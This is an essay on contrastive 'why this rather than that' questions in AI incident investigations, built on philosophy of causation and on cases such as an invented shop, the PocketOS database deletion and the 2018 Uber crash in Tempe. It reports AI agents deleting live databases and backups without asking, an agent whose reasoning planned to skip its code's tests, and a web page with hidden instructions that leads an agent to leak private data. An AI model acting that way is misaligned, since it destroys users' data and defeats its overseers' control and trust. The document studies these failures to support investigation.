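# Contrastive why-questions in AI incident investigations: what investigators, courts and regulators need answered

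## What a contrastive why-question is, and who asks one after an AI failure

A contrastive why-question asks "why did this happen rather than that?" Most everyday why-questions have the same form but leave out the second half. According to the Leiden doctoral thesis *Explanation and determination* (2011), philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve such a contrast. Omitting it seldom does any harm between friends, but it can after an accident, because engineers, judges and officials investigate the same event for different reasons and may use the same words to ask different questions. This has become a practical problem for artificial intelligence as companies hand more work to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

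In an invented case, a shop keeps its customers' records in a live database, with a second copy for testing. An engineer asks an AI agent to clear out the old test data, and the next morning the live database is gone. Why did the agent delete it?

| The question, with its second half restored | A true answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the agent delete the database rather than ask first? | The engineer had told it to finish without waiting for replies. |
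| Why did it delete the live database rather than the test copy? | A settings file listed the live database under the heading "test". |
| Why did the deletion go through rather than run into a block? | The engineer had lent the agent an access key that could delete anything the shop owned. |
| Why did this version delete the data, when last month's version looked at the contents first and stopped? | The developer had since trained the model to finish in fewer steps, and it skipped the look. |
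| Why did the shop lose its records rather than restore them by lunchtime? | The nightly backup had stopped working three weeks earlier and nobody had noticed. |

All five answers are true, so an engineer who points to the settings file and a colleague who points to the backup may argue without disagreeing about anything that happened.

The *fact* is what happened and needs explaining. The *foil* is the alternative with which the asker compares it. A *difference-maker* is a factor that, if changed, would have produced the foil instead of the fact, or made the foil more likely. The broken backup cannot explain why the agent deleted the live database rather than the test copy, because a working backup would have saved the records without preventing the deletion. The engineer's clean-up request cannot explain it either. Nothing would have happened without the request, but the agent would have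 been acting on the same request if it had deleted the test copy. Either a working backup or a correct settings file would have prevented the shop's loss, so the question about the loss has more than one good answer. The fact can also change along with the foil, as in the table's last row, where the fact to be explained is the loss rather than the deletion.

When an AI system makes decisions about people, the foil is often another person. An applicant turned down by a bank's software may want to know why it refused her but accepted a neighbour with the same income.

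### The bank robber and the missing foil

Philosophers usually introduce contrastive why-questions with a joke about Willie Sutton, a twentieth-century American bank robber. Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a blog post on scientific explanation, retells the version in Alan Garfinkel's book *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed rather than earning an honest living. Sutton's answer is correct but doesn't help the priest, because it explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, corner shops.

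The exchange almost certainly never took place. Banking Exchange's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* recounts that Sutton, in his 1976 memoir, denied saying the line and credited it to some enterprising reporter. He then gave an answer that does address the priest's question: he loved robbing banks and felt more alive inside one than anywhere else.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested three ways a listener might work out a foil that the speaker never mentioned. They split 200 people into four groups, who all read the same 15 short scenes. In one scene, Sally opens a window. The first group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three foils the asker meant. The other groups saw no why-question. One judged what could happen next, before learning what Sally did; another judged which alternative was closest to what she did;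 the last judged what could have happened instead.

Judgements about what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for expectations formed beforehand. People seem to look for what is surprising once they know the outcome. In one variant of the scene, for example, Frank wants cooler air, which the air conditioning would provide but opening the window would not. Before anything happens, a reader may well expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the puzzle is why she did not turn on the air conditioning.

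Besch and Gerstenberg told the participants to assume that the asker knew exactly what they knew, which people can rarely assume after an accident. The shop's engineer knows that agents often work through the night without asking anyone for input, but a customer doesn't, so they will find different things surprising about the same deletion.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. The foil a model picked most often was also the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. With three options, random guessing would match about 5. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead did not reliably predict the foils they chose. This is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, because all four are well behind the best current ones and each had to reply with a single letter, without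 reasoning first. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who put why-questions to a chatbot may need to state the foil. That advice is still practical despite the weak evidence, since stating the foil adds only half a sentence.

### The parts of an AI system

The difference-maker in an AI incident can be in any of several parts of the system. The central part is the *model*, a very large set of numbers used to turn text into more text. The developer sets those numbers through *training*, first adjusting them until the model predicts text well, and then rewarding the model for certain behaviour, such as following instructions or completing a programming task. Everyone who uses that version of the model gets the results of the same training, so a fault in training can cause a whole class of incidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out.

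The *prompt* is the text a model receives when someone uses it. Part of it usually comes from the company that runs the product, as instructions called the system prompt. The rest comes from the user and from any files or web pages the system adds. Changing the prompt can alter the model's behaviour overnight, without retraining. Ezell and colleagues cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt.

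A model becomes an *agent* when ordinary software, known as scaffolding, connects it to *tools* such as a browser, a command line, or a bank account. The scaffolding passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. It can fail by itself. If it cuts off half of an error message, the model works from the other half, and an investigator who looks only at the model will find nothing wrong.

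The *transcript* is the step-by-step record of what one agent received, wrote and did. It may include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Ezell and colleagues note that in one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. However, such text may not always give the real cause of what the agent did.

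*Safeguards* are barriers outside the model meant to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour. The shop could have issued a key that opened only the test copy, or required a human to confirm each deletion. Large providers also automatically filter a model's inputs and outputs, and later review the logs for anything the filters missed.

These systems can also give different outputs for the same input, which matters a great deal when explaining a single event. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. (This is why Besch and Gerstenberg put every question to every model 50 times.) Suppose the shop restarts its agent 100 times from the same point, and the agent deletes the live database in 30 of the runs. The engineer then removes the sentence about not waiting for replies,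 and the number falls to 5. The sentence made the deletion much more likely but not certain, and the agent sometimes deletes the database without it. In AI systems, a difference-maker will often change only the probability of an outcome, and a single run cannot reveal that change.

### A real deletion, and an argument about blame

A real case closely resembles the invented shop. PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database to a coding agent on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, whose account is the basis of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). During a routine job in the firm's test area, the agent hit a credentials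 problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. That single command deleted both the live data and the backups.

Several foils from the table fit. Crane wrote that the damage did not stay in the test area because Railway's access tokens worked across all of a customer's environments. Nothing blocked the command because Railway's interface accepted destructive commands without confirmation. The loss was severe because Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data, which left PocketOS with a full copy that was three months old. When Crane asked the agent why it had run the command, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and should have asked first. This explains little, because it gives the foil (asking first) but not what would have made the agent ask.

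The contrast between versions came up in a different accident, when a developer testing deletion safeguards lost a 700-gigabyte home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that an automatic switch to another model, Opus 4.8, may have contributed.

Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. Much of the internet blamed Crane. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) is named after the verdict that it was "entirely this guy's fault". Both camps can accept every fact in Crane's account. Crane compares what happened with a case where the cloud provider asks for confirmation before it wipes a disk. His critics, to judge by the readers who commented at Tom's Hardware, compare it with a case where he keeps agents away from live data and does not rely on a single backup plan. They disagree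 about who should have behaved differently, which can't be settled from log files.

### Who investigates, and which foil they need

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that regulations and standards generally give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system. Those organisations hold the operational data, but they do not see everything. The survey cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

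Developers and deployers mainly want to prevent a repeat of the failure, so a good foil is one that somebody can bring about next time. What a person can bring about depends on their role. Ezell and colleagues, drawing on aviation accident analysis, sort causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and cognitive errors such as a misread request. In their example, a web page contains hidden instructions that trick an agent into sending out private data. Better input screening or a block on the web page would have prevented this, and each answer is useful to different people. In the furniture shop case, the model's developer can address the skipped check of the contents but not the backup.

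Outside evaluators, the independent groups that test and examine models, also work towards prevention. But they want to know how the model will behave elsewhere, so they will care more about why it did not ask than about one shop's settings file. Accident boards examine the whole chain of events. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, looks for the causes of a crash, including the barriers that failed, and makes recommendations without assigning liability. It investigates transport accidents, so it deals with AI mostly when software has been driving.

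Courts that decide on liability need a narrower foil, which is what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. This foil depends on who the defendant is. If a customer sues the shop, the comparison may be with a shop that tests its backups. If the shop sues the developer, the backup matters less, and the comparison is with a developer who tested the new version properly before release. Last month's version may be the developer's own best clue, but it matters to the court mainly as evidence that a safer model was possible.

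A regulator checking compliance compares what a company did with what a rule required. This may not require a loss, since an access key that opens everything can breach a security rule even when nothing goes wrong. People who seek redress start with what happened to them. A customer wants her records back, or money, and a refused applicant wants the decision changed. Their foil is the better outcome they think they should have had, or the one somebody like them got.

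The official forms mostly leave the foil unstated. The European Commission's template for serious incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the root cause for a final report. In the OECD's more detailed scheme, the reporter marks the AI system as a direct cause or a contributing factor and can choose from categories such as human error and intentional misuse. The furniture shop could truthfully give any of its five answers as the likely cause on the Commission's form.

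## What makes an answer to "why this rather than that" correct

An answer can be true and still not fit its question, as with the shop's broken backup. Philosophers have tried for decades to define what makes an answer fit, and their accounts mostly agree about simple cases. They disagree about events that had more causes than they needed or that were decided by chance, and AI agents produce many events of both kinds.

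### From the contrast class to the difference condition

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, divides a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is a list of alternatives that includes the fact. The relevance relation is the kind of connection an answer must have to the fact, such as being a cause of it or the purpose behind it. In the shop's case, the topic is that the agent deleted the live database, and the contrast class might also include "it deleted the test copy" and "it asked first". The answer that the settings file listed the live database under "test" is correct if the agent deleted the live database and did neither of the other things, if the file did list it that way, and if the listing has the right connection to the deletion. Van Fraassen ranks such answers partly by how far they favour the fact over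 the alternatives.

Van Fraassen defends the relevance relation with a story about a guest on a terrace who complains of a tower's long shadow. In physics, the tower's height explains the shadow's length. But the owner may have built the tower that high so that its shadow would fall on the terrace, in which case the shadow helps to explain the height. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, without limits on the relation, any answer could count as correct. Someone who chose astrological influence as the relation would get correct answers from a horoscope. Kitcher and Salmon argued that if van Fraassen does set limits, he has to grant that a theory can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which he would not accept. Accident investigators can avoid most of this dispute by accepting only causes as answers.

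Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. People who each name a different one as "the cause" agree about the history and disagree only about which part matters for their purpose. Adding "rather than" to a why-question specifies the relevant part, which is whatever belongs to the history of the fact and would not have belonged to the history of the foil, had the foil happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would have been a cause of the other trips too.

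Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a counterexample to Lewis's test. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have caused his trip to Melbourne and would still not have caused one to Oxford, so it would pass the test. But it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne rather than Oxford. Under Lipton's *difference condition*, a correct answer cites a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event on the side of the foil. The Monash invitation fails this condition when Oxford has sent an invitation too.

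In the standard example, Smith has paresis, a brain disease that only people with late, untreated syphilis get, and Jones does not. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If both men had it, the answer is wrong, even though syphilis still caused Smith's illness. Most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so the answer can be correct without making the illness likely. This matters for AI agents because their worst actions are often rare.

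Lipton's condition works best with two actual cases that resemble each other. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a chapter from a Leiden thesis, calls these contrasts of parallels, meaning that the same regularity covers both cases but they turned out differently. Two overnight runs of the same agent would qualify if their outcomes differed. The condition is harder to apply to a single case. Mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which a corresponding cause was missing. Lipton acknowledged this problem, and also that he had no general definition of a "corresponding" event and no rule for cases with several differences, some of which favor the opposite outcome.

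Lipton's best suggestion for closing these gaps is that the foil determines what to hold fixed. To ask why Smith rather than Jones got paresis is to ask how Smith's past would have differed if he had stayed well, with everything he and Jones had in common held fixed. The asker doesn't need to know all the similarities. Lipton also gives a practical reason for asking contrastive questions. Someone whose car emits black smoke could have a complete list of the smoke's causes and still not know what to repair, since many of those causes also make the car run. She needs to know why it smokes rather than running normally.

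### The cause needs a "rather than" too

Everything so far puts the contrast in the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also lists the options of putting it in the cause or in both. In 2005, Schaffer defended putting it in both. On his view, causation relates four things: one event *rather than another* causes one outcome *rather than another*. The usual test is whether the alternative outcome would have happened if the alternative cause had occurred.

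*Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) uses guinea pigs to show why the alternative matters. A guinea pig with the genes BB or Bb is black, and one with bb is white. If an animal has BB, having BB rather than bb caused its colour, but having BB rather than Bb did not, since it would have been black either way. The claim that BB caused the colour therefore has no settled truth value until someone specifies the alternative.

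Incident reports often name a cause without naming the alternative to it. "The agent deleted the data because the engineer told it to finish without waiting for replies" leaves out what the engineer might have said instead. If she had said nothing about replies, the agent might have asked first. If she had told it to wait five minutes and then carry on, it might have deleted the data five minutes later. Schaffer applied this idea to law, where the alternative is lawful conduct by the defendant.

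### A small model of the shop's agent

Computer scientists have turned the difference condition into a definition that we can check line by line. It uses a *structural causal model*, a list of variables and rules that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. An *intervention* sets one variable directly and leaves the other rules unchanged. For the shop, three variables are enough to determine what the agent does, if we ignore chance for now.

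| Did the engineer request a clean-up? | Did she tell it not to wait for replies? | Which database does the file list as "test"? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Either | Asks first |
| Yes | Yes | The test copy | Deletes the test copy |
| Yes | Yes | The live database | Deletes the live database |

The last row is what happened. On the structural-model definition, an answer is a pair of values for the same variable, the actual one and an alternative. It is correct under these conditions:

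- The actual value was at least part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not happen.
- The alternative value would be at least part of a cause of the foil, in some version of the situation that interventions could bring about.
- The two values differ.

A full answer includes every variable that qualifies.

For the foil "it deleted the test copy", the file's listing qualifies, because correcting it moves us from the last row to the one above. The instruction not to wait helped cause the deletion of the live database, but it does not qualify, because the agent would have needed the same instruction to delete the test copy. Changing the instruction leads to the second row, where the agent asks. For the foil "it asked first", the instruction qualifies and the listing does not. With the instruction changed, the agent asks first regardless of which database the file lists. The clean-up request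 qualifies only for the foil "it did nothing".

The model reproduces the earlier table of answers, this time by calculation, but only because somebody wrote the rules down first. Nobody has such a table for a real agent, and an investigator has to find the rules by experiment, one intervention at a time. Some questions also involve more than one set of rules. When last month's version of the model behaves differently on the same inputs, the rules themselves differ, and the definition has to compare two models instead of two settings of one.

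### Does the foil do any work?

In 1988, the philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means no more than "why P and not Q?" On this reading, which Lipton calls the exclusion model, we explain why P happened rather than Q by explaining P and then noting that P ruled Q out.

Lipton replies that P often doesn't rule Q out. Smith's paresis, for example, didn't prevent Jones from getting it too. Even where P and Q exclude each other, the deflationary reading gives the wrong results. If Johnson and Williams both took steroids, the steroids may explain why Johnson beat Christie without explaining why he beat Williams. Yet because only one runner can win a race, the deflationary reading implies that any explanation of Johnson's victory explains equally well why he beat each of the others.

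Sober makes the point with logic alone in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. If exactly one of three things must happen, then "the first and not the second" and "the first and not the third" are both true in the same circumstances as "the first". All three statements would therefore need the same explanation. That is false in the shop's model, where the listing is the answer to one question and the instruction is the answer to another.

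Temple's reading is at least right that the conjunction has to be true before the question makes sense. It would be a mistake to ask why the PocketOS agent deleted the live data rather than the backups, because the same command deleted both.

A more serious doubt is whether every explanation needs a foil. Lewis thought that some why-questions are plain: they ask for some of an event's causal history without comparing the event to anything. They can also have a negative answer. If someone asks why the CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, the answer may be that it was a coincidence. In Salmon's example, an urn holds four red balls for every green one, and someone happens to draw a green ball. Salmon thought that the urn's contents explain why the ball was green but not why it was green rather than red, and so that the explanation has no foil. Sober answers that the contents explain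 why the ball was green rather than purple, so the explanation does have a foil.

That reply saves the principle only by supplying a foil nobody had in mind. Who is right matters little for an investigation. A timeline of the night's events is a good answer to a plain "what led up to this?", and readers can draw their own conclusions from it. But a finding that somebody will act on needs a specific foil. As Lipton says of a famine, simply asking how things would have been different without it is hopelessly indeterminate, because there are so many ways for a famine not to happen.

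### When removing a cause changes nothing

People often judge whether something caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. If it would not have, that thing is a *but-for cause*. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) retells for engineers two old puzzles in which this test fails. In the first, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match would have been enough to start the fire, so neither is a but-for cause. In the second, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown hers, so her throw isn't a but-for cause either.

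The same problem arises with AI systems because developers and users often repeat instructions. Suppose the shop's system prompt also tells the agent never to wait for replies. If only that line or only the engineer's sentence is deleted, the agent still goes ahead. An investigator who tests one change at a time will therefore conclude that neither instruction mattered.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of *actual causality* repairs the test by applying it under altered conditions. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause if changing it would change the outcome once some of the other variables are set in a permitted way. If the second match is set aside, the outcome depends on the first. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw. The difficult part is deciding which settings to permit, and versions of the theory differ.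 Some count each match as a cause, while others count the two together as the cause and each match as part of it.

The arsonists case is fairly easy to explain contrastively. If the foil is a forest that did not burn, the difference-maker is the pair of matches, because removing only one would not have prevented the fire. No single factor answers that question, so investigators who want a single-factor answer will have to ask a different one.

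*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. In one scene, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to reproduce the crash, as are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, although those two alone would not have caused it.

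Yaacov and colleagues call the smallest set that reproduces a failure a *sufficient explanation*, and the smallest set whose removal prevents it a *necessary explanation*. An engineer needs a sufficient explanation to reproduce a rare failure in the laboratory and a necessary one to prevent it, and she can't deduce either from the other. "Smallest" here means that no part of the set would do on its own, so a scene can have several explanations of each type.

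Elimelech and colleagues also divide responsibility among the factors. Each factor's *degree of responsibility* is one divided by the number of factors in the smallest set that has to change. Each arsonist gets a half, as would the engineer's sentence and the line in the system prompt in the shop example. This is useful for deciding what to examine first, but it doesn't measure blame, because a careless instruction and a sensible one would both get a half.

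### Can anyone explain why the unlikely thing happened?

The simulated car behaves the same way every time it meets the same scene, but an agent built on a language model usually doesn't, because it picks its words partly at random.

Lewis held that we can explain why a chance event happened, but never why it happened rather than the alternative. A chance event has a causal history like any other, and we can use that history to answer a plain why-question. But the history up to that point would have been exactly the same if the process had gone the other way, so the contrastive question has no positive answer, whatever the odds were.

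Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise because if chance events have explanations, so do contrasts between them. As Sober reports it, Hitchcock's test counts a factor as relevant to the contrast if, assuming that either the fact or the foil happened, the factor changes the probability of the fact. Sober thinks passing this test is not enough to explain the contrast. On that assumption, any factor that changes the probability of the fact changes the probability of the foil by the same amount, and a factor that made the fact *less* likely would also pass. Sober requires the answer to describe what caused the fact and prevented the foil, and to make the fact more probable than the foil.

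When the agent deletes the shop's live database in one run, the three views differ on whether the engineer's sentence about not waiting explains why it did that rather than something else. As before, the agent deletes the live database in 30 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 5 of 100 without it. Suppose that with the sentence it deletes the test copy in another 60 runs and asks first in 10, and that without the sentence it deletes the test copy in 10 and asks first in 85.

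| The foil | Lewis | Hitchcock's test | Sober's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asked first | No | Relevant: of the runs that did one or the other, 75% deleted the live database with the sentence and about 6% without | Yes: 30 runs against 10 |
| It deleted the test copy | No | Not relevant: the share is a third either way | No: 30 runs against 60 |
| It did anything other than delete the live database | No | Relevant: 30% against 5% | No: 30 runs against 70 |

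The last row is the hard case because the unlikely outcome happened. Elzein notes that philosophers still disagree significantly about whether contrastive explanation requires determinism at all. For incident work, Sober's rule seems too strict. If one sentence in a prompt raises the rate of a catastrophic action from 0.1% to 2%, the developer would want to know, even though the action remains far less likely than its absence.

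Lewis's argument also needs adjusting, because the randomness in these systems is usually not the kind he had in mind. The software typically gets its random numbers from a deterministic formula, so a full enough log might show that the formula produced different numbers in two runs. By Lipton's condition, that difference can be a correct answer, but it is nearly useless because forbidding a particular number would not prevent another deletion.

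The puzzle mostly disappears when the question is about a *rate*. If we ask why the agent deleted the live database in 30% of runs rather than 5%, the answer is the sentence, because it was the only thing the engineer changed. Which runs go wrong is a matter of chance, but over enough runs chance has little effect on the proportion that do. Lewis's account allows for this answer, since he also accepts explanations of a general kind of event, which describe what the histories of many such events have in common.

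A correct answer about the rate doesn't establish why a single event happened. In the run that destroyed the shop's records, the agent might have deleted the database even without the factor that explains the rate.

### Putting a number on a single event

The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a given factor, given that both occurred. Investigators cannot measure it directly by experiment, because they cannot run the same event both with and without the factor. But Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed how far experimental and observational data can narrow its possible range.

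Write x for the factor and y for the outcome, so that P(y|x) is the share of runs with the factor in which the outcome occurs. When an experimenter decides which runs have the factor, the probability of necessity is

- at least [P(y|x) − P(y|not x)] / P(y|x), or zero if that is negative;
- at most the smaller of 1 and P(not y|not x) / P(y|x).

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 60% of runs when its prompt contains no warning and in 15% when it contains one. The factor is the missing warning. The lower limit is (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60, or 75%. The upper formula gives 0.85 / 0.60, which is more than 1, so the upper limit is 100%. If the agent took the harmful action in a run without the warning, the chance that a warning would have prevented it is between 75% and 100%.

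The limits come from counting outcomes in 100 hypothetical runs, each with one fixed outcome without the warning and one with it. Sixty runs are harmful without the warning, and 15 are harmful with it. If all 15 are among those 60, the warning would have prevented harm in the other 45, or 75% of the 60. At the other extreme, if all 15 are among the 40 runs that were harmless without the warning, it would have prevented harm in all 60, or 100%, but caused harm in those 15.

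If we assume that a warning never causes the harm, we can discard the second possibility, and the answer becomes exactly 75%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, or "no prevention". It would be natural for a seat belt but is riskier for a language model, because an agent warned not to touch the live database also learns that there is one it could touch.

Sampling makes it unclear what "this run, but with the warning" means. If the software draws fresh random numbers, the agent will avoid the harmful action 85% of the time. If it reuses the numbers from the original run, the figure may be different, because the new prompt changes the probabilities to which those numbers apply. The limits hold in either case, which is a good reason to report them rather than a single figure.

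The limits can be high even when the harm is rare. In the example where a sentence raises the rate from 0.1% to 2%, the lower limit is 95%. A clear effect doesn't guarantee high limits, however. If the harmful action occurs in 90% of runs without the warning and 60% with it, the limits are 33% and 44%. The warning clearly helps, but in any given case where it was missing and harm occurred, the harm would probably have happened even with the warning.

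These numbers give a useful lower limit, but real ones may not. Mueller (2021) found that the limits are often too loose to be informative, while the assumptions needed for an exact figure are often too strong to defend. The formulas also treat the rates as known. A later paper by Li, Mao and Pearl, also titled *Probabilities of Causation*, examines how large the samples must be. With only 20 runs of each kind, 3 harmful runs with the warning would give the same 15%, but the true rate could easily be from about 3% to 38%. At 38%, the lower limit would fall from 75% to 37%, even if the other rate were exactly right.

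The calculation also has a built-in foil, which is that the outcome does not occur. If y is "the agent deleted the live database", a run in which it instead deleted the customer list from another server counts as a success. An investigator who wants to know whether the warning would have made the agent stop and ask has to count the runs in which it stopped and asked.

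## Choosing the comparison: what the system should have done instead

Somebody has to choose an investigation's foil, and the choice can decide who gets the blame. There is a short argument that investigators should state their foil and defend it:

1. Every failure has many possible foils.
2. Different foils pick out different causes.
3. Those causes point to different responsible parties.

An investigator who leaves the foil out still takes a position on who should change, but gives nobody a chance to dispute it. The shop's five questions illustrate the first premise, and the third holds wherever different people manage the access keys, the backups and the training. The second premise is easier to reject, because someone might argue that one cause is the most important whatever anyone compares the event with.

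### How norms pick out a cause

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that what people call "the" cause is usually a deliberate human act or something abnormal, and that what counts as abnormal depends on the comparison. A fire started by a dropped cigarette also needs oxygen, but we call the cigarette the cause and the oxygen a mere condition, because oxygen is there whether or not buildings burn. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a delicate process, a leak that let it in would be the cause of a fire. In Hart and Honoré's example of a famine, a farmer comparing this year with one of ordinary rain blames the drought, while an international food agency comparing the government with one that stores grain blames it for not building up reserves.

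*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) proposed a mechanism for such judgements that fits an experiment Knobe had run with Ben Fraser. In the experiment's scenario, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants and professors both take them, though only the assistants are allowed to. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. She would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, yet participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to deny that the assistant did.

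Hitchcock and Knobe argue that norms influence which alternatives seem relevant, and that those alternatives shape our causal judgements. We readily imagine the professor obeying the rule, but we don't think to imagine the assistant giving up a pen she was entitled to. "Norm" here covers what usually happens as well as what ought to happen.

Philosophers disagree about whether such experiments reveal anything about causation itself or only about how people talk. The second premise holds either way, because both people belong to the causal history and the norm affects only which of them we mention. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe note that we don't need the idea of "the" cause to make predictions, and suggest that it helps us find good places to intervene. That is a fair reason for an investigator to look for broken rules, but some violations are much easier to see than others. For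 example, an investigator is more likely to notice a phone by the driver's seat than the lack of a safety department.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. This timeline condenses the one in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

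| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Nowhere in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere: it treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | By turns nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around her |
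| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path, with a collision imminent |

The sensors detected her in good time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

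Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the car did not brake hard. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting, while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

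The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact.

If the foil is that the car braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, the one-second delay is only part of the answer, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, puts the impact speed in the low to middle thirties (mph) even without the delay. Uber later raised the limit fourfold, which would bring that speed down to the low twenties. "It braked at once" therefore describes at least two foils, and removing the delay makes a large difference only in the one with the higher limit.

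The car probably would have missed her altogether only if the software had identified sooner what she was doing. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the simulated car stopped in time. This was Uber's test of its own repairs. The new software also differed from the old in several ways, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

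**An attentive operator.** The car was finishing a curve when its radar first detected the woman, and drivers in a curve don't usually look outside their lane. The NTSB took this into account and, using braking tests at the site, allowed an attentive operator two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting. It concluded that such an operator would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force. With this foil, the operator's phone use is the difference-maker.

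Investigators can compare the system with a different design. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking system on, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed track, using a dummy with a bicycle. Under this comparison, the answer is that Uber disabled a working safeguard without fully replacing it.

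**A different safety culture.** The operator spent 34% of her driving time on public roads looking down towards the phone. Why did Uber not catch her? A camera in the car recorded her, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched the recordings before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. This foil goes back furthest in time and is the hardest to test. Braking tests can show when a driver had to react, but nobody can rerun the crash with a better-managed company, and a second crew member might have grown bored too.

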